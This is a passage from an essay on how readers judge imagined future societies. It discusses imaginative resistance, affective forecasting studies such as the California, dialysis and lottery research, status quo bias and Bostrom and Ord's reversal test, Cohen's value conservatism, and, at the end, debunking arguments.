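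Real readers may not refuse worse values much more often than better ones. Adam Green links resistance to *moral dumbfounding*, in which people feel strongly that something is wrong but can't explain why. He thinks we resist most when a story defends something that our community considers beyond discussion. On this view, how strongly we resist mainly reflects our community's current standards. Those standards are sometimes right, as when they condemn killing baby girls, but past communities have been confidently wrong.

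Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that prejudice affects resistance too. Audiences come to side with Walter White in *Breaking Bad* despite his terrible crimes, but she thinks they find it harder to side with equally wicked women, such as Amy Dunne in *Gone Girl*. She attributes this to the fact that these women also break expectations about how women should behave. Her evidence is a handful of characters who differ in many ways, so audiences could be responding to how the characters are written instead.

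Readers may also resist imagining futures in which people have altered their bodies. *Imagining wrong* describes four experiments in which people were more forgiving of imagined harm than of imagined abnormal uses of the body, which they took as a sign of bad character. The participants judged individuals, not societies, but readers might well find a future with strange bodies harder to accept than one with more violence.

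Readers may refuse to accept an author's moral judgment even when they have no settled opinion of their own. In *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict*, Anna Mahtani gives the example of a character called Lucy who does something morally ambiguous. If the author announces that Lucy acted rightly, readers will resist, even though they don't believe she acted wrongly. They may just want to make up their own minds. A future society would probably contain many practices we have never considered, and an author's praise could put readers off them simply because readers want to judge for themselves.

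We learn more from a refusal when the reader can explain it. Weatherson's account suggests asking which facts about the practice make it wrong. Giselda's act is wrong because a child loses her life, and the child's sex does nothing to justify it. If a reader objects to a future in which nobody marries, we can ask whether the people there are lonely, whether anyone forces them to stay single, and who looks after the children. If the reader still objects after hearing reassuring answers, they may think that marriage is valuable in itself, and philosophers can examine that claim directly. A reader who can't find a reason may still be right, but should be less confident.

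Readers also accept moral claims that they would reject if they thought about them. In Jean Craighead George's novel *My Side of the Mountain* (1959), a fourteen-year-old boy runs away from New York to live alone in a hollow tree. His father turns up months later, is impressed, and goes home the next day without him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bradford Skow didn't question this when he first read the book, and he thinks most readers don't either, because they resist a story's moral judgement only when something makes them ask whether it is correct. An author who wants readers to accept a bad father or a bad society may therefore do better not to call them good.

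## How well people predict their feelings in a changed life

A reader may accept a future society's values and still expect to be miserable there. That expectation is an *affective forecast*, a prediction of how someone will feel after an event or in changed circumstances. Researchers can check some of these forecasts by comparing them with reports from people who go through the change or already live that way.

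Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, summarise one account of how people predict their feelings. You imagine an event, notice how imagining it makes you feel, and use that feeling to predict how you would feel if it happened. A novelist does much of the imagining for you. If a chapter about a society without families makes you feel lonely, you may conclude that the people in it are lonely.

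Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, in *Affective Forecasting* (2003), list four things people can get right or wrong when they predict a feeling: whether it will be pleasant, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. Coleman (2022), in a review also titled *Affective forecasting*, says people rarely mistake a pleasant future for an unpleasant one, but often misjudge the strength and duration of their feelings.

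### Sunshine and satisfaction

In Schkade and Kahneman's *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), 1,993 students at two Midwestern and two Southern California universities rated satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Some rated their own lives, while others rated the life of a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests.

Students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, Californians were 0.01 points more satisfied. But Midwestern students predicted that Californians would be 0.57 points more satisfied, and Californian students predicted a difference of 0.64 points.

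The students were right that Californians like their weather better. Satisfaction with winter weather differed by about four points between the regions. But they wrongly expected this to make much difference to overall life satisfaction. Someone in Ohio imagining life in California thinks about sunshine, while someone living there mostly thinks about exams, money and friends. Psychologists call this error *focalism*, which means giving too much weight to whatever you are paying attention to.

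Two other results support this explanation. Students rated climate as more important for somebody in the other region (3.28 out of 5) than for somebody in their own (3.06). And when Schkade and Kahneman allowed for how satisfied students expected people to be with the winter weather, the predicted advantage in overall satisfaction disappeared.

Nobody in the study moved, so it doesn't show how moving affects people. Students who hate the cold may already have gone to California, and those who stayed in Michigan may mind it less. The results do show that students in both regions misjudged how satisfied people already living in each place were.

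### Coping, and the moment of change

People also forget that they will cope. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long bad events would upset them. It proposes that this happens because we don't notice our "psychological immune system", a set of mental habits that soften bad news. Someone turned down for a job may soon decide that the job was wrong for them anyway, but they don't expect this beforehand.

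Coleman describes people who had bowel surgery, some of whom could later have it reversed. Those whose surgery was irreversible were *more* satisfied with their lives, perhaps because people come to terms with a condition more easily once they stop waiting for it to end. The two groups could also have differed medically, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

People can also mispredict their feelings by picturing the moment of change instead of the years after it. Schkade and Kahneman point out that *becoming* paraplegic is very different from *being* paraplegic. A newly paralysed person thinks about the paralysis constantly, but later spends much of the day thinking about food or gossip. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed that bad moods were more common than good ones (43% against 32%), while those with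 a paraplegic friend or relative guessed that good moods were more common (53% against 20%). Friends may be a little too optimistic, but they have seen what a paraplegic's ordinary days are like.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested forecasts about serious illness. They studied 49 people with kidney failure who had their blood filtered by a machine three times a week, and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times and prompted them to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

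| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Their own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The measured difference in mood between the groups was 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Healthy people predicted that dialysis would lower their mood by about 1.05 points, roughly eight times as much. They expected their average mood to be unpleasant, so this is an exception to Coleman's rule. Most of them were told to imagine at least a year on dialysis, so the question wasn't about the shock of the first few weeks.

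The patients made the opposite mistake. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but healthy people averaged only 0.83. Most patients had presumably been healthy once, so remembering a way of life doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of it. Riis and colleagues suggest the patients were imagining the relief of recovery, much as Orwell's man with toothache imagines happiness.

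Only about a third of the patients the researchers approached took part, but those who declined and answered a short questionnaire reported a similar average mood. Patients may also have lowered their standards and called a moment "very pleasant" that a healthy person would have called "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this because the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings persists on scales with clearly defined points. They add that healthy people may fear illness for reasons other than mood, such as its effect on what they can achieve.

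### The dispute over the size of the error

In a typical study of this kind, researchers ask people to imagine that their candidate has lost an election and to predict how happy they will be "in general" a few days later. After the election, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning politics. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that many people misunderstand the prediction question. Because they have just imagined the defeat, they think they should say how they will feel *about the defeat*. The researchers then compare this prediction with people's general mood, and the difference looks like an error.

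Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 students before and after Barack Obama's victory over John McCain in 2008. McCain's supporters predicted they would be very unhappy if Obama won. A few days after the election, those asked how happy they were in general were happier than they had predicted by 1.44 standard deviations, a very large error. But those asked how happy they were about Obama's election gave almost exactly the answer they had predicted.

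In a separate survey, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the "in general" question said they had thought it was about the election. Levine and colleagues then tried to make the meaning clearer to students predicting their reaction to an exam grade by first asking how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who did worse than they had expected, this reduced the average error from 1.94 to 0.63 points on a nine-point scale.

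They also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis left out studies that contradicted its argument, used a poor classification, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and recorded some results wrongly. The table shows the average overestimate in standard deviations, with Wilson and Gilbert's corrections where they recalculated it.

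| How researchers asked about the actual feeling | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | not recalculated |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | not recalculated |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50 |

The corrected figures come from the reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013). Only seven studies asked about the event immediately, and different decisions about four of them changed the average error from zero to half a standard deviation. The pooled results therefore can't settle whether people accurately predict their feelings about an event. In the corrected figures, the error is still largest when researchers ask about feelings in general after a delay.

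One disagreement was whether two minutes counts as a delay. To test this, Levine and colleagues asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper article about a child's death. The average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article averaged 4.33 if asked immediately, 3.41 if they first answered questions about how well it was written, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. These results support the decision to treat short interruptions as delays. They also support Wilson and Gilbert's broader view, because the feeling faded much faster than people had expected.

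Wilson and Gilbert suggested instead that the extra questions had changed the exam result by making students think about the rest of their lives, which would reduce focalism. But both questions were about the grade, and the students who answered them expected to think about it as often as the others did. Levine and colleagues' explanation seems better supported, though clearer wording removed only part of the error.

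In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) asked 706 people to predict how they would feel if Donald Trump won the 2016 election. On average, people predicted the strength of their feelings about his victory almost exactly, with an error of 0.04 points on a nine-point scale. But they overestimated how often they would have those feelings by about 14% of the day, and how long they would be in the corresponding mood by about 12% of the day. The error about mood roughly doubled between the week of the election and three weeks later.

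In the same research, 643 students slightly overestimated how strongly they would feel about an exam grade, so even forecasts of a feeling's strength aren't always accurate. Patel and Urry describe the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding overestimates, some underestimates and some accurate predictions.

When someone judges an imagined society, how often they would have a feeling usually matters more than how strong it would be. Suppose a reader thinks they would hate living in a city where cameras record everyone. They may be right about how they would feel when they thought about the cameras but wrong about how often they would think about them.

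Rare feelings can still be important. Levine and colleagues mention parents whose child died years ago and whose everyday mood may be much as it was before the death. These parents are right to dread losing another child, even if the loss would change their average mood very little.

### Whether people return to their old level of happiness

*Hedonic adaptation* is the partial or full return of a person's happiness to its earlier level after a change. The best-known evidence for it is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which people often cite as showing that lottery winners and paralysed people end up equally happy. It compared 22 major lottery winners, 22 other people, and 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average present happiness was:

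- Lottery winners: 4.00
- Comparison group: 3.82
- Accident victims: 2.96

The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others. Schkade and Kahneman describe the study as finding "only small differences" between paraplegics and the comparison group, but the gap was 0.86 points on a five-point range. People were surprised because the victims' average was above the middle of the scale.

The lottery result is also weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The winners were slightly happier than the comparison group, and a study with 22 people in each group would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The winners did get less pleasure from everyday activities, which fits Orwell's idea that happiness depends on contrast. But nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won or the accident victims' happiness before their accidents, so the study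 couldn't show that anyone had returned to an earlier level of happiness.

The psychologist Richard Lucas used better data, from annual surveys of the same people. In a 2007 study, he followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from several years before they became disabled to several years after. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered very little.

This seems to conflict with the dialysis study, but the dialysis patients mainly reported their mood from moment to moment, whereas Lucas's participants judged their lives as a whole. Riis and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction and found no significant difference, but with 49 pairs they couldn't rule out a drop at the lower end of Lucas's range. They also had no record of the patients' lives before the illness.

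Lucas found that Germans who divorced became less satisfied as the divorce approached and recovered gradually afterwards, but not completely. Those who later divorced had been less satisfied even before they married, which explains some of the difference between divorced and married people. In a study of unemployment, Lucas and his colleagues found that people didn't fully regain their earlier satisfaction even after finding new jobs, and that having been unemployed before didn't make a new spell of unemployment any easier.

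The effects of good fortune can last too. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Because chance decides who wins, they could compare people who had been equally likely to win a large prize. Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign of the effect fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. So money can improve how people judge their lives for years without doing much for how they feel each day.

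Coleman argues that people adapt less to depression and chronic pain than to many physical disabilities, because an anxious or aching person can't easily think about something else. The students in the Midwest hadn't learned to like their winters either. So people may not get used to everything a future society does to them.

### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

A more careful person might avoid the errors described so far. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some forecasts are impossible however careful you are. She builds on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves.

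Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it. They tell you that it's wonderful, and that you can't understand it while you are human. She thinks that having a first child puts people in much the same position. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, you have to compare how good each life would be for you.
2. How good a life would be for you depends partly on what it would be like to live it.
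3. You can't know what some lives are like until you live them.
4. So you can't choose such a life rationally in the usual way.

The new life may also change what you care about. A human who values sunlight and vegetables might become a vampire who is glad to be rid of both, and it isn't clear which preferences should be used to judge the change.

The third step doesn't apply to everything unfamiliar. Paul accepts that you can reject being eaten by sharks without having experienced it. Similarly, a reader doesn't need to live in a future society to know that it would be bad to starve there.

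Several philosophers reply that you can choose rationally without knowing what the new life is like, as long as you have evidence about how good it is. Richard Pettigrew recommends treating the value of the new life like any other unknown quantity. For example, if your present life is worth 6 out of 10 to you, and 70% of people like you who had children ended up with lives worth 8 and 30% with lives worth 3, the expected value of your life with children is 6.5.

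0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

The expected value is 6.5, so you have a reason to go ahead, even though you don't know what an 8 feels like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa defend a similar view. The dialysis study supports their view, since healthy people would have made much better forecasts by copying the patients' average than by imagining.

Paul answers that averages may not apply to you, and that someone who chose to become a parent purely because of a survey would be ignoring their own point of view. The first problem seems manageable, because an average is still evidence, even if it is uncertain for any one person. Setting aside your own point of view is a more serious problem when the experience changes people's preferences, since vampires may recommend being a vampire only because they have become vampires.

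Amy Kind questions the third step instead. She thinks people can learn to imagine new experiences by combining and adjusting ones they have had, and that some are much better at it than others. If she is right, a good novelist could guide readers through those adjustments. But readers can't easily tell whether the result is accurate, and confidence would have been a poor guide for the people who imagined dialysis.

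Paul suggests that you can choose a new life because you want to find out what it is like. That might justify your own move to a strange city, but it is a poor reason to declare a society good for the millions of other people who would have to live in it.

The replies from Pettigrew and the others depend on asking people who have already had the experience, such as parents, and no one has lived in a society that has never existed. So Paul's argument is harder to answer for imagined futures than for the personal choices she wrote about. If it succeeds, readers have equally good reason to doubt forecasts of misery and forecasts of bliss.

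### From a changed life to a different society

Schkade and Kahneman began their research wanting to know how well people could predict the effects of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations. They suspected that people would exaggerate the harm. Their study didn't test this, and even if it had, satisfaction ratings would have left out anyone killed by a flood or heatwave.

Several errors would make a good society look worse than it is:

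- Readers may fix on one disturbing feature, such as children growing up without parents, and neglect the pleasant meals and friendships in the background.
- They may forget that people find ways to cope with customs they dislike.
- They may imagine their own first week there.
- They may assume that people elsewhere are less satisfied in general. In the California study, students rated their own lives at 2.79 on average but the lives of similar students elsewhere at 1.99. That gap is larger than the advantage they wrongly gave to California.

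Other errors would make a changed life look better. A hungry reader may imagine the first good meal and not the thousandth. Coleman reports that kidney patients expected a transplant to improve their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, but a year later they reported an improvement of about 15. Readers may also overlook dull, persistent problems such as mild anxiety, which are hard to dramatise and which people may never get used to.

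Focalism can therefore make a society seem better or worse than it is, depending on what the author makes readers notice. Suppose a society has one shocking feature worth −1 to the people who live there and ten unremarkable advantages worth 0.3 each, for a total of +2. A reader who gives the shocking feature three times its proper weight, and the advantages half of theirs, gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 and rejects a good society. If the society instead had one striking benefit and ten unremarkable drawbacks of the same sizes, the same reader would approve of a bad one.

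More description might reduce this error. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues mention, college sports fans made less extreme forecasts about a win or a defeat after writing down in detail how they would spend the following days. A novel that describes many ordinary days could have a similar effect, while one that keeps returning to the same strange custom would probably make readers' forecasts more extreme.

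Studies of lotteries, illness and elections may be a poor guide to how people would feel in a radically different society. These events usually leave much of a person's life as it was, and people adapt partly by turning their attention to what hasn't changed. Someone who moved to such a society might find that their work, family, food and humor had all changed at once. Adapting to that could take far longer than the studies suggest.

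Lottery winners also become richer than the people around them. If everyone became equally rich, nobody would gain that advantage or lose friends to envy. A study of individual winners can't measure the net effect of these two changes.

People born into the society have no change to adapt to. Adaptation researchers study whether people return to their usual level of happiness after a change, but a different upbringing might give people a different usual level. Average reported life satisfaction differs by several points out of ten between the happiest and unhappiest countries, so it's reasonable to think that the usual level can differ between whole societies. Some of the gap, though, may come from how people in different cultures answer such questions.

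The California study comes closest to the right comparison because its questions were about people who already live in a place, not newcomers. But its students all lived in the same country, and most differences between a present society and a distant future one would be much larger than a difference in weather.

A married reader who imagines a future in which nobody marries pictures losing a husband or wife, and may be right about how painful that would be. But people who grew up in that future would never have had a spouse to lose. To judge their lives, the reader would have to consider whom they love, who looks after them when they are ill, and whether their contentment is an adaptive preference, like that of Huxley's conditioned citizens.

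## Status quo bias and the reversal test

A reader who dreads a future without marriage may be overrating marriage because it is what people have now, which is an example of status quo bias. People rarely notice this bias in themselves, so Bostrom and Ord devised the *reversal test* to check for it. They designed it for debates about raising human intelligence, but it can apply to many other proposed changes.

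### How much people favour what they have

In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave each student either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar at random, then offered to let them swap. About half the students should have received the gift they liked less, but about 90% kept what they had. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, though, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this needn't be irrational.

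Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered each customer six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was their current service.

| Customers | Preferred their own service | Preferred the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable, more expensive | 60.2% | 5.7% |
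| Less reliable, cheaper | 58.3% | 5.8% |

About 60% of customers with the reliable service wanted it, compared with about 6% of those without it. The customers weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so their needs may have differed. Those accustomed to power cuts might also have bought generators, which would make better service less useful to them. Still, such differences would have to be very large to explain a tenfold gap.

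Experiments with random assignment avoid this problem. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked people to make imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Many more people chose an investment when they read that much of the money was already in it, even though switching would cost almost nothing.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of these experiments with 311 Americans and then another 316. They found the bias in three, most strongly when people divided a road safety budget. Describing a split as the current one at least doubled the odds that people would choose it, compared with describing a different split as current. They found little sign of the bias when people chose the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most people already know which colours they like, and that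 changing the order costs them nothing. They recommend caution about claims that the bias is pervasive.

Judging a distant society seems more like dividing the budget than choosing a colour, because readers have few settled preferences about it and can't be sure how it would work. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* also suggests that the bias may depend on how much the options differ, and a distant society would be very different from ours.

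One cause of the bias is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they said the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. A novel about the future can have a similar effect if it dwells on what people have lost, such as families or Shakespeare, and treats the end of disease as background.

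### The reversal test

Suppose you think that raising the average level of intelligence would make the world worse. In the reversal test, you consider whether *lowering* it would make the world better. Most people would say no. They must then believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it, and they need to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, according to Bostrom and Ord.

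A graph of how good the world would be at each level of intelligence may rise and fall several times. Each peak is a *local optimum*, where a small change in either direction would make the world worse. At almost any other level, a small change in one direction would make it better. If the graph has 100 possible levels and three of them are peaks, a level picked at random has only a 3% chance of being a peak. Someone who rejects both a small increase and a small decrease in intelligence is claiming that we happen to be at a peak.

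The same reasoning applies to how long people live. Bostrom and Ord quote *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which Leon Kass chaired. The Council worried that a much longer life might be worth less because its end would be out of sight. It noted that, if so, people might already be living too long. But it said it wouldn't want to shorten lives and didn't consider the present average lifespan ideal.

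If the Council thinks that both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it needs to explain what is special about the present length. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about thirty years over the twentieth century. Someone in 1900 could have used the same argument to defend the lifespan of that time, and the two defences can't both be right unless the best length has changed.

The test doesn't always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and we'd have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles. A critic of a change can also pass the test by favouring a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes giving parents more genetic control over their children, but he seems to think parents already have too much influence, so he isn't defending the present level.

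### Reasons to stay where we are

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to answer the test and reject all of them in the case of intelligence.

**Evolutionary adaptation.** A trait may already be at its best level because evolution put it there. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have removed people with much worse ratios. It's less plausible for intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and make birth more dangerous, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced those problems. Evolution may also never have produced a useful combination of mutations. And it favours whatever helps people to reproduce, which can include cruelty, so even a trait that is ideal for reproduction may be bad for human happiness.

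**Transition costs.** The United States might be better off with metric units but still be right to keep its own, because switching would be expensive. Similarly, smarter children would need new school curricula. Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs come only once while the benefits continue, and that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons.

**Risk.** A change might turn out much worse than we expect, or much better, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses, weighted by probability, are greater than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe couldn't have foreseen science or medicine, let alone poetry, music and humour. We may be just as unable to foresee the benefits of becoming more intelligent.

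But the *Australopithecus* couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons either. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) accepts that greater intelligence would probably have lengthened their lives but sees no good reason to think it would have made them happier. He points to evidence that people in some pre-industrial societies are at least as happy as those in industrial ones. The story shows that people could reject an enormous benefit because they can't imagine it. It doesn't show how often unimaginable benefits outweigh unimaginable harms, because it is a single case, and we, the intelligent descendants, chose it.

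**Person-affecting ethics** holds that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do, but have no moral reason to create new people just because their lives would be very good. Bostrom and Ord reply that enhancement could benefit existing people too. Nobody thinks it would be good for them to eat lead paint and become slightly less intelligent, so it's odd to deny that becoming slightly more intelligent would help them. A huge increase in intelligence might turn someone into a different person, but children also change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't consider that bad for them.

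Transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics could all be good reasons not to change our society into the one in a novel, but they don't show that the novel's society is bad for the people who grow up there. For example, a country that already uses metric units doesn't have to pay for switching to them.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the *double reversal test*, to take all four answers into account at once. In it, a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear.

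With invented scores, average intelligence changes like this:

- Before the poison: 100
- With the poison and no therapy: 90
- With the poison and the therapy: 100
- With the therapy after the poison has gone: 110

Most people would approve of the therapy. Once the chemical begins to disappear, the only way to keep average intelligence at 100 is to damage people's brains again, perhaps by adding more poison to the water, which seems absurd. And if 110 is better than 100 at the end of the story, it's hard to see why it would have been worse at the beginning.

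"The status quo" can mean the present level or whatever happens if nobody acts. A simple proposal for enhancement departs from both, but in the story the two differ, because keeping the old level now requires action. The same test works for lifespan. Suppose we slow ageing to offset pollution that shortens lives, and the pollution later clears. People would then live longer than before, and it would be strange for everyone to take up heavy smoking to return to the old lifespan.

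The philosophers Christian Weidemann and Alfred Nordmann have criticised the double reversal test, and Clarke could find no other philosopher who had used it in published work. One possible weakness is that people may reject the last step because poisoning a water supply is terrible, whatever the right level of intelligence is. Bostrom and Ord accept that harming people may differ morally from failing to help them, but say they are asking only about consequences. Readers may find it hard to separate the consequences from the morality of the act.

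We could check by changing one detail, as Hofstadter recommends. Suppose the therapy wears off unless people renew it every year. Once the poison is gone, people can renew the therapy and keep their intelligence at 110, or let it lapse and return to 100. Anyone who would refuse to pour in the poison but happily let the therapy lapse was probably reacting to the poisoning, so their refusal doesn't show that they think 110 is better. The original version is more convincing if most people would renew the therapy. I expect they would, but that is only a guess.

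### Who has to give reasons

The reversal test requires defenders of the status quo to justify their position. Nordmann objects, comparing this demand to the way creationists treat evolution as unproven because biologists can't offer absolute proof. Clarke replies that the comparison fails because creationists ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, while there is no similar body of evidence that enhancing intelligence is wrong.

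Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify what their opponents have to prove, that they overlook one way of proving it, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

Failing the test is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because people often can't explain judgements that are correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that biased people fail to give a good reason 90% of the time and unbiased people fail 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. A failure would raise the probability of bias from 50% to about 64%, and the judgement could be true even if it were biased.

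People can also defend some customs by pointing out that they have survived generations of trial and error. This defence is reasonable if communities were free to vary the custom and compare the results, but poor if the custom survived because it suited the powerful, as slavery did for thousands of years. It also doesn't apply to the average level of intelligence, which no society has been able to choose.

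The reversal test can detect only status quo bias. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, contrasts this with an opposite bias in favour of progress. Someone who likes a fictional society because it is new and exciting would pass the test easily, since they don't think the present level is best.

### Keeping what is valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping existing things that are valuable, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He argues that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and that in either case a better substitute will not do. He also thinks that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

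*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) illustrates this with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives him twice as many animals as before and ten more children. The animals may be adequate compensation, but the new children don't make up for the loss of the first ones. Cohen extends something like this attitude to paintings, institutions and traditions.

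If Cohen is right, someone could reject both an increase and a decrease in intelligence without making a mistake, because either change might destroy a valuable way of life. Nebel calls this only a "partial" rescue, since the reason to preserve that way of life may be weaker than the reasons to change it. He also shares a suspicion, which he attributes to *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013), that Cohen's view is itself a case of status quo bias, though he thinks the bias is sometimes rational.

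Preferring the status quo isn't rational when the existing thing has no value of its own. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right, without accidents, confusion or cost. Driving on the left isn't valuable in itself, so there seems to be no reason to prefer it just because people do it now. Cohen's principle also doesn't justify preserving injustice. Nebel thinks that preventing harm usually matters more than preserving valuable things, though we may still have reason to regret what we lose.

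A case that Xiao and colleagues take from Samuelson and Zeckhauser is harder to classify. A mining project was going to displace a small German town, and the authorities offered to build a new one at their own expense. The residents chose a plan much like the old town, whose layout had developed over centuries and was probably inefficient. This might be status quo bias, or the residents might have been trying to preserve their neighbourhoods and habits, which Cohen could defend. He would have more trouble defending a copy of the old streets for its own sake, since the originals were going to disappear anyway.

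Someone who cares only about producing the best outcome can accept many of Cohen's examples too. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that a thing's history can be part of its value. On this view, a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* would be worth less than the original, so we could refuse to trade the original for the copy without giving up any value. The paper adds that we may still have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create new value, which would support Cohen.

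If marriage is valuable, Cohen's principle gives us a reason not to abolish it, but it doesn't show that a society that has never had marriage is bad.

### Societies that differ in many ways

The reversal test works best for small changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose there is one best lifespan, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200 years, and that lives get steadily worse on either side of it. If people now live to 80, anyone who thinks that both 75 and 85 would be worse must believe that the best lifespan is between those two ages, which has a 5% chance of being true. But anyone who thinks that both 40 and 160 would be worse must believe that the best lifespan is between 40 and 160, which has a 60% chance. The Council on Bioethics was worried about *substantially* longer lives, so its position may be less suspicious than it appears.

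We could divide the large change into small ones and ask about 85, then 90, and so on. Somebody who objects to 160 would then have to say where things start to go wrong. This is useful, but at each step they have to judge from the point of view of people whose lives are less like their own, so their answers become less reliable.

The reversal test is harder still to apply to a whole society. It needs something that can go up or down, such as intelligence or lifespan, but Huxley's World State has no obvious opposite. If a society differs from ours in ten ways, and each could change in either direction, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Our society is very unlikely to be the best possible in all ten respects, so a better one probably exists. But that gives us no reason to think a particular novel describes it.

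The value of one change can also depend on another. Suppose our society scores 5 out of 10. A shorter working week alone would lower the score to 4, because many people see their friends at work. More social clubs alone would also lower it to 4, because they'd cost money and people wouldn't have time to go. Together, the two changes might raise it to 8. A reader could be right to reject each change on its own and still be wrong to reject the two together. The opposite can also happen. Longer lives and larger families might each be good, but together they could cause severe overcrowding.

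The reversal test is therefore better suited to ordinary reform. *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett 2020) describes an approach in which reformers identify particular injustices and propose narrow solutions. If a reformer suggests raising a tax or shortening a prison sentence, we can easily ask about a change in the opposite direction.

For a whole society, we could instead swap the starting point, as Kolber and De Brigard did with the experience machine. If you had grown up in the future without marriage and then read a novel about our society, you might be horrified that people promise to live with one person until they die, and that many of them break the promise or end up widowed and alone. If you can imagine rejecting our society as firmly as you now reject theirs, your dislike of theirs may come largely from where you started. But you still wouldn't know which society was better,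 just as the Californian customers' preferences didn't show which electricity service was the better deal.

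## When intuitions about unfamiliar worlds should be discounted

Someone who rejects a future without marriage has some reason to distrust that reaction if growing up in that future would have led them to reject our society instead. This is a simple *debunking argument*, an argument that a belief or intuition deserves less trust because of what caused it.

### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments two premises and a conclusion:

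1. A certain cause explains why someone believes a claim.
2. That cause doesn't track the truth.
3. So the person isn't justified in believing the claim.

The clearest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Kahane also mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

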